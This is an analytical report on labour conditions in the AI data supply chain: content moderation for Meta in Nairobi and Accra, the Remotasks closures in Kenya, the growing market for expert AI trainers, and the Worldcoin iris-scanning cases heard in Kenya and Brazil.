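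Pay in the two cities is hard to compare. Teleperformance says base pay in Accra is more than double the minimum wage, and Sama claimed to pay four times the minimum in Nairobi. But the two countries have different minimum wages, and Teleperformance's figure excludes bonuses. Foxglove says bonuses make up much of the pay in Accra and depend on targets that sometimes allow only 20 seconds for a video. How managers calculate the bonuses is unclear, so moderators cannot easily predict their pay. In Nairobi, Motaung's complaints included irregular pay.

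Accounts of the moderators' housing in Accra conflict sharply. Foxglove says moderators sleep two to a room in run-down quarters with limited electricity and no clean water, and that their employer at one point asked them to share beds. Teleperformance told MyJoyOnline and other reporters that it offers housing in "one of the most upscale" neighbourhoods of the city, with air conditioning, gyms and pools. Housing isn't among the main complaints in the Kenyan cases. But many moderators in both cities came from other countries, and losing the job put more than their income at risk. Sama's closure left many without work permits, and a migrant in Accra who lives in employer-provided housing could lose that housing too.

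Moderators in Nairobi and Accra have made much the same complaints about psychological care. Sama said its moderators had unlimited mental health support, but the moderators said they had too little access to counsellors. Doctors have since diagnosed some of them with work-related post-traumatic stress disorder. In Accra, moderators told Foxglove that they needed a manager's approval to step away after watching content such as a beheading, and that managers often refused. Teleperformance denies that the care is inadequate. It says it employs its own mental health professionals, who are registered with the local authority, according to DW's *Africa's content moderators want compensation for job trauma*. One moderator from east Africa attempted suicide, and Teleperformance then ended his contract.

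The clearest difference is in the legal remedies. The moderators in Nairobi had a union campaign, pending lawsuits and a court order that protected their contracts, while those in Accra had none of these. Carla Olympio, a Ghanaian lawyer who works with Foxglove, told reporters that Ghana's laws haven't caught up with virtual work. She believes a personal injury claim could still succeed, which would set a precedent by extending workers' protections to psychological harm.

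Much of the detail about Accra comes from Foxglove, which was raising money for its investigation there and preparing to sue. Its co-executive director, Martha Dark, called the conditions the worst she had seen in six years, according to Graphic Online's *Facebook facing lawsuits in Ghana over impact of extreme content on moderators*. The Bureau's reporters heard similar complaints from moderators. There is good evidence that conditions in Accra were bad, but weaker evidence that they were worse than at Sama, because that comparison comes mostly from the claimants' side.

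### The smart-glasses footage and the end of Sama's contract

Sama kept labelling data for Meta in Nairobi after the moderation work left in 2023. Some of this work was for Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. Annotators labelled objects in the footage and read transcripts to check whether the assistant had answered properly.

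On 27 February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published interviews with some of these annotators, who had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," said one, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026). In one video, a man's glasses kept recording in a bedroom and filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing.

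Meta said people review what users share with its AI to improve the product, and that it gets "clear user consent" for this. The man may have accepted Meta's terms of service, but his wife probably did not know the glasses were recording. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta, its Kenyan counterpart announced an investigation, and a federal lawsuit followed in the United States, according to Fortune (2026).

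Arends (2026) interviewed a Sama employee, identified as Grace, for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Grace said that Meta emptied the annotators' task queues around midnight on the day of the exposé. She also said that Sama's managers threatened to "deal with" the people who had talked and began looking for them. Meta confirmed that it had paused its work with Sama in March while it looked into the claims. On 16 April Sama announced that Meta was ending a major contract and that 1,108 Sama workers would be made redundant, more than four times as many as in 2023.

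Meta and Sama disagree about why their contract ended. Meta told the BBC that Sama "don't meet our standards", in a statement that MyJoyOnline republished. Sama replied that it had consistently met the standards for operations, security and quality, and that nobody had ever notified it of a failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, one of the moderators suing Meta, thinks the standards were "standards of secrecy". Grace said Sama's managers gave the exposé as the reason. Meta did not address the allegation that it was punishing workers for speaking out.

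It is not known where the work went. Tech-ish noted that neither company has said whether the glasses footage was part of the contract that ended. Meta may have given the tasks to a contractor in another country, automated them or dropped them.

Okeyo writes in *AI Worker Cooperatives and a Strategy for Tackling Safe Havens* that Sama had earlier threatened to relocate to Uganda. Nothing indicates that Meta's work went there, but Okeyo argues that such threats can help companies even if they are never carried out, because politicians fear losing the jobs. Kenya's president, for example, publicly hinted at changing the law to prevent lawsuits against outsourcing companies.

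### A survey of Kenyan data workers

During the layoffs, the WageIndicator Foundation, which collects data on pay, and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, surveyed Kenyan data workers. *Life After Meta* (2026) reports preliminary results from 57 people. Their average age was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree.

No minimum wage covers data work itself, but 94 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned what WageIndicator calls a Living Tariff, which is enough for a self-employed person to live on after paying for expenses such as insurance, internet access and electricity.

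In the month before the survey, women earned an average of about 21,800 shillings (roughly $170) from their main platform or firm, and men about 26,100 (roughly $200). WageIndicator did not adjust these averages for hours worked, and some men reported as many as 229 paid hours in the month. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work on top of their paid hours. Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future.

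The survey is too small to describe Kenya's data workers as a whole. Men were about half of the sample, so "two in ten men" means about six people. Participation was voluntary and the association helped distribute the questionnaire, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The timing also probably increased the number who worried about their jobs.

Even so, the results suggest that the minimum wage is a poor measure of whether data workers can live on their pay. They also give some idea of what Sama's former employees face. Grace earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax after more than ten years at Sama. She said this "wasn't really enough", but it was more than either average in the survey. The association says many of the workers it has met plan to move to other platforms or leave Nairobi. Those who move to platforms will often give up an employment contract for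 self-employment, and so will have less protection even if they stay in the city.

### The court cases in late 2026

No Kenyan court has yet decided whether Sama or Meta violated the moderators' rights. The employment court postponed its rulings in February 2026. On 22 April, in cases it had combined, it ordered a Meta director and several people who had given evidence for Sama to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). It also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. Mutemi said the decision finally made a hearing on the substance of the case possible, but the court had not set a date.

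The moderators who sued in 2023 each want a year's salary and 30 million shillings in damages. For about 185 people, the damages would total a little over $40 million. The Associated Press reports $1.6 billion, but it probably confuses this case with the Ethiopian one, in which the petitioners want a fund of 1.6 billion for victims of hateful content. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators brought another suit against Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million).

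The Ethiopian case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026 for a hearing on whether the petitioners may add new evidence. Five days later, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, a campaign group that Mutemi directs, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

In Ghana, Foxglove and Olympio's firm have been preparing two lawsuits since 2025. One would be over psychological harm to a group of moderators, and the other would be over the dismissal of the man who attempted suicide. Neither is known to have reached a court.

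### The four questions

Workers had little protection in practice when Sama opened its moderation office. Kenya's constitution guarantees union rights and fair pay, and its judges proved willing to hear claims against a foreign company, but the government did little for workers. Kings Korodi, who co-founded an advocacy group for African tech workers, told Arends that officials lag behind because they are "incentivized to attract outsourcing investment". There is no evidence that Meta chose Nairobi because protection was weak. Kenya's good internet access and widespread English would have attracted outsourcing firms anyway.

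Sama announced the closure of its moderation office before any court had ruled. The work left Kenya after a judge had stopped Majorel from doing it there, and that order is the best explanation for the move. The reason for the break with Sama is less clear. The exposé and the two lawsuits may have prompted it, or Sama may have wanted to drop distressing work that was hurting its reputation.

Meta's annotation work counts against the claim that enforcement drives work away. The company kept buying annotation from Sama in Nairobi for three years after the first court orders, although former moderators were suing both companies. The orders did not restrict annotation, so Meta did not need to move it to get around them. But if Meta had only wanted to avoid Kenyan courts, it could have moved this work in 2023 as well.

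The moderators in Accra were less protected in practice than those in Nairobi, mainly because nobody had yet gone to court for them. It is less certain whether Ghana's written law is weaker overall. The 2026 contract can't be compared because no destination for its work is known.

Commercial reasons could explain some of these decisions, since Meta has also ended moderation contracts in countries with stronger labour law. In Barcelona, a subsidiary of the Canadian company Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after Meta ended its contract, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). Lawyers for both companies told a court that the layoffs were for economic reasons. But more than half of the workers had started legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in, and a minority union calls the layoffs retaliation. The Spanish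 case is therefore consistent with either an ordinary cutback or Meta dropping contractors whose workers sue.

Publicity is the most likely reason the annotation contract ended, since the work stopped within weeks of the exposé and no court had restricted it. Meta also had a commercial motive to drop a contractor whose employees had told reporters about customers' private videos. If that was why the contract ended, Meta was paying partly for the workers' silence, much as Wambalo alleges.

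## Remotasks leaves Kenya and expert annotators are hired in richer countries

In March 2024, Scale AI closed its annotation platform Remotasks to workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Meanwhile, its newer platform, Outlier, was recruiting graduates in the United States and Europe to train chatbots, usually for much better pay. Richer countries enforce more labour protection, so this hiring is the main counterexample to the claim that data work moves toward the least protected people. But people in Nairobi seem to be doing some of the work that Outlier reserves for people in Canada or Italy.

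### The closures of March 2024

Remotasks was popular with young Kenyans who had no job or a badly paid one. They used it to write copy, label media and train AI models (Musau, 2024, *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*). In early March the platform emailed them that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from 8 March and would pay for completed work. The email gave no specific reason (Wanga, 2024, *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*). By the following Tuesday the website blocked Kenyan visitors.

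Many workers learned of the closures only when they tried to log in, according to Gold's Computerworld summary of Rest of World's investigation. A company spokesperson blamed an administrative error for the poor communication and attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols". Remotasks also stopped accepting new workers in India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland. Poland, unlike Nigeria, has EU labour law, so the company doesn't appear to have been retreating from countries that had begun to protect workers.

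Some Kenyans blamed the closure on a young Remotasks worker whose meeting with President William Ruto had drawn attention to the platform. Citizen Digital's *X users trying to find a scapegoat for Remotasks closing* quotes one user who accused him of jeopardising the incomes of thousands. There is no evidence for this theory, but the company had given people little other explanation.

### The dispute over unpaid earnings

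*Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) reports that workers had lost access to their earnings three months earlier, in December 2023, when AirTM, the payment service that held the money, told them it was investigating funds from Remotasks. AirTM later froze their accounts because of claims that they had obtained the money improperly, and returned it to Remotasks. Mophat Okinyi, who had worked for both Remotasks and Sama, interviewed other Remotasks workers after the closure. One of them, Chris, could not pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Another, Victor, had been counting on the money for his sick child's medical bills.

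When Rojas asked about the closures for AFP in October 2025, Scale acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya. It said it had closed accounts because labellers had broken its internal rules, and that it had paid for all completed tasks. Kenya's Data Labelers Association was considering legal action at the time.

Both accounts of the money could be true. Remotasks may have paid for every completed task, and AirTM may then have sent some of the payments back. Nobody independent has published findings on whether the workers had earned that money honestly. Rule-breaking by individuals would explain an email that ended operations in a whole country only if Scale had decided that fraud there was too common to police account by account. That would fit the AirTM investigation and the talk of security, but it is a guess.

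### Why language models raised the demand for experts

Most adults can learn to draw boxes around pedestrians in images, but writing example answers for a chatbot requires fluency, and judging an answer about drug interactions requires medical knowledge.

Some of this work was done in rich countries from the start, not moved there from Nairobi. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, used preference feedback from crowdworkers who all lived in the United States. More than 70 percent of them had an undergraduate or master's degree, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025).

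凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains the technical reason demand for specialists then grew. Training on human ratings had made chatbots good at sounding clever, but they were still too unreliable for much serious work. Programming was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trying thousands of times and keeping what works. There is no such automatic check for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

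AI companies therefore set out to create one, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes work in their field good. In an invented example, an employment lawyer might require an answer about a dismissal to name the right statute, give the deadline for a claim and mention an exception that beginners miss. If the lawyer writes ten such criteria and an answer meets seven, it scores 7 out of 10, and the model can practise raising its score much as it does with code.

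Developers can't have a model write all of this material. Sarah Gumpinger, who builds an AI system that gives feedback to trainee professionals, told Cunningham (*Teaching AI to think*, 2026) that using AI-written sample answers meant the system was "reviewing itself". Her company hires 25 to 50 people at the right skill level to write answers for a single exercise.

### How the platforms find experts

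Three 19-year-olds from the San Francisco Bay Area founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, using AI interviews. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day each, which is more than three quarters of what women in WageIndicator's Kenyan survey earned in a month from their main platform or firm.

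One of Mercor's recruits, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, was a content marketer who had lost her work to AI. A LinkedIn post promising at least $45 an hour led her to a video interview with an AI called Melvin, which asked detailed questions about her CV. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and lists of criteria. Nobody told her who the client was. She liked the work and the pay, and was saving for a deposit on a flat. After two days Mercor paused the project, then cancelled it a few days later.

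Other experts have similar reasons for signing up. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and people with new advanced degrees who can't find a first job. They work through Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Economic hardship also brings people in rich countries to these platforms, although it is seldom as severe as it was in Venezuela.

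### What the work pays in 2026

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys in October. Few trainers earn close to that. Mercor estimates in *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) that American AI trainers average $31 an hour, with the bottom quarter earning about $18.50 to $21 and the top tenth earning $100 or more.

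Pay also varies enormously within a profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms by the median hourly rate they advertised around the start of December 2026, wherever they hire:

| Field | Best-paying platform | Worst-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
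| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Only part of the gap comes from hiring in different countries. Even among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. These are advertised rates, not earnings, and some of the advertisements are old. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 an hour for programmers, but one of its listings had been up for nine months.

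The differences between countries are clearer in routine work. Cunningham gives a rate of $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines. In Kenya, Chinese companies recruit students over WhatsApp to label video for as little as $5.42 per shift of up to 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*. That is about 45 cents an hour for a full shift.

The buyer can narrow these gaps. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its contractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. If this minimum applies everywhere, a contractor working for Anthropic has much less to gain from moving to a poor country.

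### Where the work is done

The best recent figures come from Deel, which handles hiring and payroll for other firms. Its *State of Global Hiring Report* counted more than 70,000 AI trainers working for over 600 organisations in 2025, and 58 percent of the trainers were in the United States. Another 7.2 percent were in India, 4.6 percent in the Philippines, 2.1 percent in Canada and 1.7 percent in Kenya, according to Cunningham, who works for Deel.

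But Deel counts only contracts that pass through its own software, so it misses many workers whom platforms pay in other ways and the students whom Chinese companies recruit over WhatsApp. Kenya's share of its count is about 1,200 people, hardly more than the 1,108 whom Sama alone laid off in 2026. If the world has at least two million data workers, the 200,000 Americans in Oxford Economics' estimate are at most about a tenth of them. Most data workers probably still live in poorer countries, while the United States has a large share of the better-paid work.

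This better-paid work was still growing in 2025. The number of general AI trainers that companies hired across borders through Deel rose by 283 percent that year, though from almost nothing two years earlier. Because these hires crossed borders, the growth was not limited to American companies hiring Americans. Routine labelling has no comparable count, but Cunningham expects automation to reduce it first, and WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* raises the same worry about Kenya's outsourcing industry.

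Many advertisements for AI training jobs exclude people in most of the world. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings, of which 96 percent were remote but only 18 percent were open worldwide. One of the listings, AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI*, offered up to $100 an hour in 16 countries, including Argentina, Romania and Ukraine. None of the 16 were in Africa or Asia.

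Other expert jobs are open far more widely, and some platforms will pay a high rate almost anywhere when the skill is rare enough. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* lists a Mercor role at $80 to $90 an hour in most countries. OpenTrain AI's *Remote AI training and data labeling jobs in the Philippines* (2026) includes a role at $100 to $200 an hour for psychologists who know Cantonese and English.

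### Insecure work in rich countries

The American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who also interviewed 15 workers at length, covers the lower-paid end of the market. At the median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, a worker would earn $22,620 a year. Only 23 percent of respondents had health insurance from their employer, and 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

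Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent were in jobs that paid for this time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting earns about $11.75 an hour across all 37 hours.

Unpaid training also lowers workers' real hourly pay. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, by the research group AlgorithmWatch, includes an interview with John, a literature student in Brighton who started on Outlier at $15 an hour, just above the British minimum wage. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his pay to about $11.25 an hour. Other Outlier workers estimated their real rate at about $4 in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are individual guesses, but AlgorithmWatch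 heard similar complaints in more than 50 interviews.

Workers in rich countries can also lose their jobs after organising. In September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people who were helping to train Google's Gemini, after several had complained about pay gaps and asked for better conditions. "They just want docile annotators," one of them, Andrew Lauzon, told Rojas. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said GlobalLogic was responsible for its workers' conditions.

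AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that the industry is driving a "race to the bottom" in both rich and poor countries, rather than sending bad jobs abroad and keeping good ones at home. The survey supports only part of this. It took place once, so it can't show that conditions are getting worse, and $15 an hour is about 33 times what the students in Kenya get. But an American on a contract without guaranteed hours, sick pay or an explanation when the work stops shares some of the insecurity of a Kenyan locked out of Remotasks.

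### Lawsuits over employment status

American courts can decide that a company has misclassified its self-employed workers and owes them the rights of employees. Workers have brought several cases against the annotation companies:

- In October 2024 a federal lawsuit accused Scale AI, Outlier and a staffing firm, HireArt, of dismissing more than 500 workers without the required 60 days' notice.
- In December 2024 Steve McKinney sued Scale in San Francisco for misclassification and "wage theft". He says Scale promised him $25 an hour and paid only part of it.
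- In January 2025 a San Diego annotator sued Scale over unpaid overtime and rest periods.
- In May 2026 a lawsuit in Texas accused Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits, according to Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*.

More lawsuits may follow, as Clarkson Law Firm invites people who have worked for Scale, Outlier or Alignerr to come forward in *AI Trainer / Tasker Misclassification*. Bindley (2026) reported in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* that Mercor's contractors have also sued the company over how it collected and exposed their personal data.

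Mercor has asked the Texas judge to send the misclassification case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, a private arbitrator will hear the named worker's claim, and the other 30,000 workers probably won't get a joint trial. A contract can keep workers out of court even in the United States, where courts are much stronger than in Venezuela.

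Losing such a case would cost a platform money but might not make it leave. An American employer's share of payroll tax is 7.65 percent of most wages. On Mercor's $4 million in daily pay, that would be at most about $306,000 a day, plus overtime and benefits. A company that pays a lawyer $400 an hour is unlikely to look for a cheaper country over an extra 8 percent. The added cost might matter more for routine raters at $15 an hour, whom the company can replace more easily.

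### The trade in verified accounts

To join Outlier, a worker submits a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Outlier pays customary local rates, so a verified account from a rich country is worth money to someone in a poor one. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by AlgorithmWatch's reporters, investigates the resulting trade in these accounts.

Some people buy an account, while others work on someone else's account and share the pay with the owner. To hide where they are, they use a residential proxy, which routes their internet traffic through a home connection in the right country. A residential proxy is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN.

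The reporters offered a Kenyan seller $70 for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. He took the money, asked for $30 more, then another $50, and never handed over the account. An Indian account cost only $25 because Outlier pays so little in India.

The reporters also posed as a Romanian account owner willing to give a worker 40 percent of the earnings. Six Kenyans replied. Victor said he worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half. Jonathan, who specialises in mathematics, showed evidence that he had been using an Italian account. Mugo said he managed a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

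At 40 percent of $35 an hour, a Kenyan would get $14, far more than local video labelling pays. But the account owner can keep the money, and the worker can hardly complain to Outlier or to a court. The trade therefore moves some work from a fairly well-protected country to people with almost no protection, as the claim predicts, but the platform didn't choose the move. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, looks for signs of fraud and deactivates suspicious accounts.

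Nobody knows how large the trade is. The WhatsApp group the reporters joined had about 1,000 members, some of them plainly swindlers rather than workers. Some of Deel's contractors may also give false locations, but about one in seven of the trainers listed as American would have to be working elsewhere to bring the American share below half. False locations probably don't change the general pattern, but they make small differences between countries unreliable. They also make it harder for a developer to know whose judgment its model has learned from.

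### Has the market split in two?

Cunningham describes a "bifurcated labor market", in which routine work gradually disappears and demand for experts persists. Pay is extremely unequal, but figures from Deel and Mercor don't show two separate groups with a gap between them. On Deel, 30 percent of AI trainers earn $15 to $20 an hour, 19 percent earn $50 to $75, and 6 percent earn $100 or more. The other 45 percent fall in other pay bands, many of them perhaps between $20 and $50. Mercor puts the American median at $25 to $33, in the middle of this range.

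Skill alone doesn't decide who gets the expensive work either. If Victor and Jonathan's accounts are accurate, some people in Kenya can do maths and chemistry tasks well enough to pass as Canadians and Italians. A shortage of capable people therefore doesn't fully explain why developers exclude Kenya, though they may have other good reasons, such as a need for native speakers or a fear of fraud. American legal questions are different, because few lawyers outside the United States could answer them properly.

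The lowest-paid work differs most from the rest of the market. According to Rojas, Remotasks still paid about one cent in 2025 for some tasks that could take hours. Hardly anyone in a rich country would accept that pay, so this work stays where people have few alternatives.

### The four questions

Remotasks arrived in Kenya when platform workers there had little protection, and Kenya still has no law on annotation. Most of the expert work went to countries with stronger courts and higher minimum wages, although the platforms avoided many of the resulting costs by treating workers as self-employed.

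No Kenyan court or inspector is known to have acted against Remotasks before it left. Scale may have been alarmed when a Kenyan judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer" in June 2023, since a similar ruling could have made Scale responsible for thousands of people. But Remotasks left Nigeria and Pakistan at the same time, and the ruling had no force in either country. In the United States, the platforms kept recruiting after workers began to sue them in 2024. This is only modest evidence against the idea that legal pressure drives work away, because a lawsuit puts less pressure on a company than a judgment does.

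Workers in the countries that gained the expert work were at least as well protected as workers in Kenya. But no evidence shows that the tasks Kenyans lost in March 2024 went to Americans. Scale may have sent the routine tasks to another poor country or dropped them, while a different kind of work grew in richer countries.

Skill and language explain the hiring of doctors, lawyers and native speakers better than differences in worker protection do. In hiring for general writing and mathematics, the platforms' worries about fraud and their clients' preferences may matter as much as skill. Weak protection better explains how Remotasks could leave Kenya abruptly, since the workers had no notice period, no severance pay and no clear way to recover the money AirTM had sent back.

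## Worldcoin: paying people to have their irises scanned

Worldcoin, now called World, gives people a digital proof that they are human and have signed up only once. To get it, they let a metal sphere called the Orb photograph their eyes. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded the project, and its main developer is Tools for Humanity, which has one American and one German company. The Conversation reported at the official launch in 2023 that users in most countries were also entitled to some of the project's cryptocurrency.

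Iris scanning is the kind of data collection a company might move abroad to escape consent rules at home. Worldcoin ran its early tests mostly in developing countries, but several of those countries later enforced their rules as firmly as any European country.

### What the Orb records

The Orb photographs a person's face and irises (Torpey, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, 2026). It then converts the iris image into a numeric code and encrypts it on the device, according to TechMoran's *Kenya Confirms Deletion of Worldcoin Biometric Data* (2026).

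An iris code is a long string of ones and zeros. In the standard method, software finds the coloured ring around the pupil, measures its texture at many points and records each measurement as a 1 or a 0. Two photographs of the same eye produce codes that match in most places, while codes from different eyes match in only about half, as two series of coin tosses would. The system treats two codes as coming from the same eye if fewer than a set share of their digits differ.

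To stop anyone from signing up twice, the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone who has already joined, so even rare errors are a serious problem. Fortune (2023) reported more than 2.1 million registrations by the end of July 2023. Suppose the system wrongly matched two different people once in a million comparisons. A newcomer would then face 2.1 false matches on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−2.1), so the Orb would turn away about 88 percent of honest people. With one error in a billion comparisons, it would turn away about 0.2 percent. Training software to be that accurate takes a very large number of pictures of real eyes.

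### What the company kept from the test phase

The company got these pictures from its test users. It told Kenya's data protection regulator in 2022 that the first stage of the project was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". BuzzFeed News found that Worldcoin had captured and stored almost half a million iris scans. The company promised to anonymise and delete users' biometric data once it had perfected its systems, but gave no date.

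One version of Worldcoin's consent form covered several uses at once, including comparing people's codes, training AI models on iris images and training staff. Users also agreed to let the company send their data to Germany and other countries to train neural networks.

To prove that a user is human, the company needs to compare codes but has no lasting need for the photograph, whereas training the recognition system requires the photographs themselves. A person who wanted a World ID had a reason to accept the first use but gained little from the second. In their early tests, therefore, Worldcoin's staff were collecting AI training data from people's bodies.

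### How Worldcoin recruited its test users

In 2022, Guo and Renaldi reported in MIT Technology Review on how Worldcoin found people to scan. One morning in December 2021, Iyus Ruswandi, a furniture maker in the Indonesian village of Gunungguruh, heard from his mother that a technology company was giving out social assistance at the local Islamic primary school. Some people had been queuing since 6 a.m. Village officials handed out numbered tickets, while Worldcoin's representatives collected email addresses and phone numbers and pointed the Orb at people's faces. Ruswandi asked one of the representatives which charity this was but learned nothing new.

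Worldcoin's representatives also went to other villages in West Java, and to campuses, metro stops and markets in two dozen countries, most of them developing. They offered cash (often in local currency), Worldcoin tokens, AirPods and promises of future wealth, according to a passage of the investigation in Pixel Envy's *Worldcoin’s First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*. They sometimes paid local officials too. An operator in Sudan told the reporters that some people there did not understand what a digital currency was, according to Disconnect.

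According to a 2023 summary in MIT Technology Review, the reporters concluded that Worldcoin's representatives had used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged and failed to obtain meaningful informed consent. The reporters also argued that most test users were never the intended customers and were "simply grist for Worldcoin's neural networks".

Alex Blania, the chief executive, replied that the reporters had looked at the test operation of a young company with few staff. That may explain some of the disorder, but a small company could still have told people in the queue that it wasn't a charity. In the Kenyan court case, the company said that participation was voluntary and informed, and denied exchanging ordinary currency for personal data.

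### Kenya's regulator and the 2023 suspension

The fullest record of the Kenyan operation is the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). Much of the case concerned an impact assessment, which a company must complete before it starts risky data processing. The assessment describes what the company will collect, how this could harm people and how the company will reduce the risk. Kenya's regulations treat biometric data, large-scale collection and new technology as signs of high risk, and Worldcoin's project involved all three.

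Kenya's Communications Authority told the court that Worldcoin had operated without an assessment from May 2021 to January 2022. The data protection regulator discovered the project only in March 2022. The company's lawyers sent an assessment in June, which the regulator found inadequate. On 23 June the regulator told the company to restrict processing for 60 days or until it could show a clear legal basis. The company said in July that it had stopped Orb sign-ups, but on 14 September its lawyers said it would proceed.

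The judge, Roselyne Aburili, later called this "utter defiance" of the June directive. But 60 days from 23 June ended on 22 August, so the company could have argued that the restriction had lapsed. The regulator also acted inconsistently. It registered the German company as a data controller on 15 September, the day after the lawyers' email, and the American one in April 2023.

On 30 May 2023 the regulator gave the company a clearer order to immediately stop collecting sensitive data. The company disputed the regulator's objections, and in July it was scanning the public. Each person scanned received 25 tokens worth about 7,000 shillings (roughly $45 to $50), almost a third of what women in WageIndicator's later survey of Kenyan data workers earned in a month. The company also paid Orb operators for each person they enrolled.

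Some users got much less than 7,000 shillings. Quartz reported that fraudsters in the crowds found newcomers who had no way to turn tokens into cash and gave them $7 for tokens worth about $60. On 2 August the government suspended Worldcoin's operations, and in September the regulator cancelled both registrations.

### The High Court judgment

Four organisations and the Katiba Institute, which had also joined the Ethiopian lawsuit against Meta, asked the High Court to stop the collection permanently. On 5 May 2025 Aburili largely agreed with them.

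She found that the company had not carried out the impact assessment the law required. The company pointed to the document it had sent in June 2022 and updated in September 2023. Even if that document had been adequate, the company had scanned Kenyans long before writing it, and an assessment can't prevent harm from data already collected.

Aburili also found that people's consent was not free, specific or informed. It was not specific because the company asked for a single agreement to many uses, so nobody could accept the identity check and refuse the AI training. It was often not informed, as government investigators found that some staff had installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the privacy notice was in English, not Swahili. It notes that English is the main language of less than 4 percent of Kenyans, though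 many more learn it at school.

Her reasoning about payment is weaker. She wrote that vulnerable people might find the tokens "an irresistible incentive", and concluded that consent was not free. She described the scheme as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". But the claimants were organisations, and her judgment cites no testimony from anyone who had queued for a scan. The tokens may well have been irresistible to some people and just a welcome extra for others.

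The judgment forbids the companies from collecting or using Kenyans' biometric data without an adequate assessment, or with consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency, but it doesn't ban iris scanning in Kenya. Aburili gave them seven days to destroy the data they already had, under the regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months later, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026).

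Nora Mbagathi, who directs the Katiba Institute, welcomed the deletion and said that Africans in particular are "considered an extractable data source". But the court's order covers the personal data and does not mention software trained on it. If the company used Kenyan images to improve its recognition system, it may still benefit from them.

### Brazil's ban on payment

Brazil's data protection authority acted faster than Kenya's. It opened an inquiry on 11 November 2024, soon after the project launched there, and in January 2025 it banned payment for iris scans. The company said it complied with all Brazilian laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans* (2025).

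The authority left scanning itself legal. Its board argued that money can become a person's main or only reason for agreeing, and that it distorts the decision more when the person is under more financial pressure. In a written vote, *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*, board member Sabbat (2025) adds that the scanning points were concentrated in outlying districts and places where many low-income people passed by. Many users apparently did not know they were joining a global identity system. The authority also worried that the processing was irreversible.

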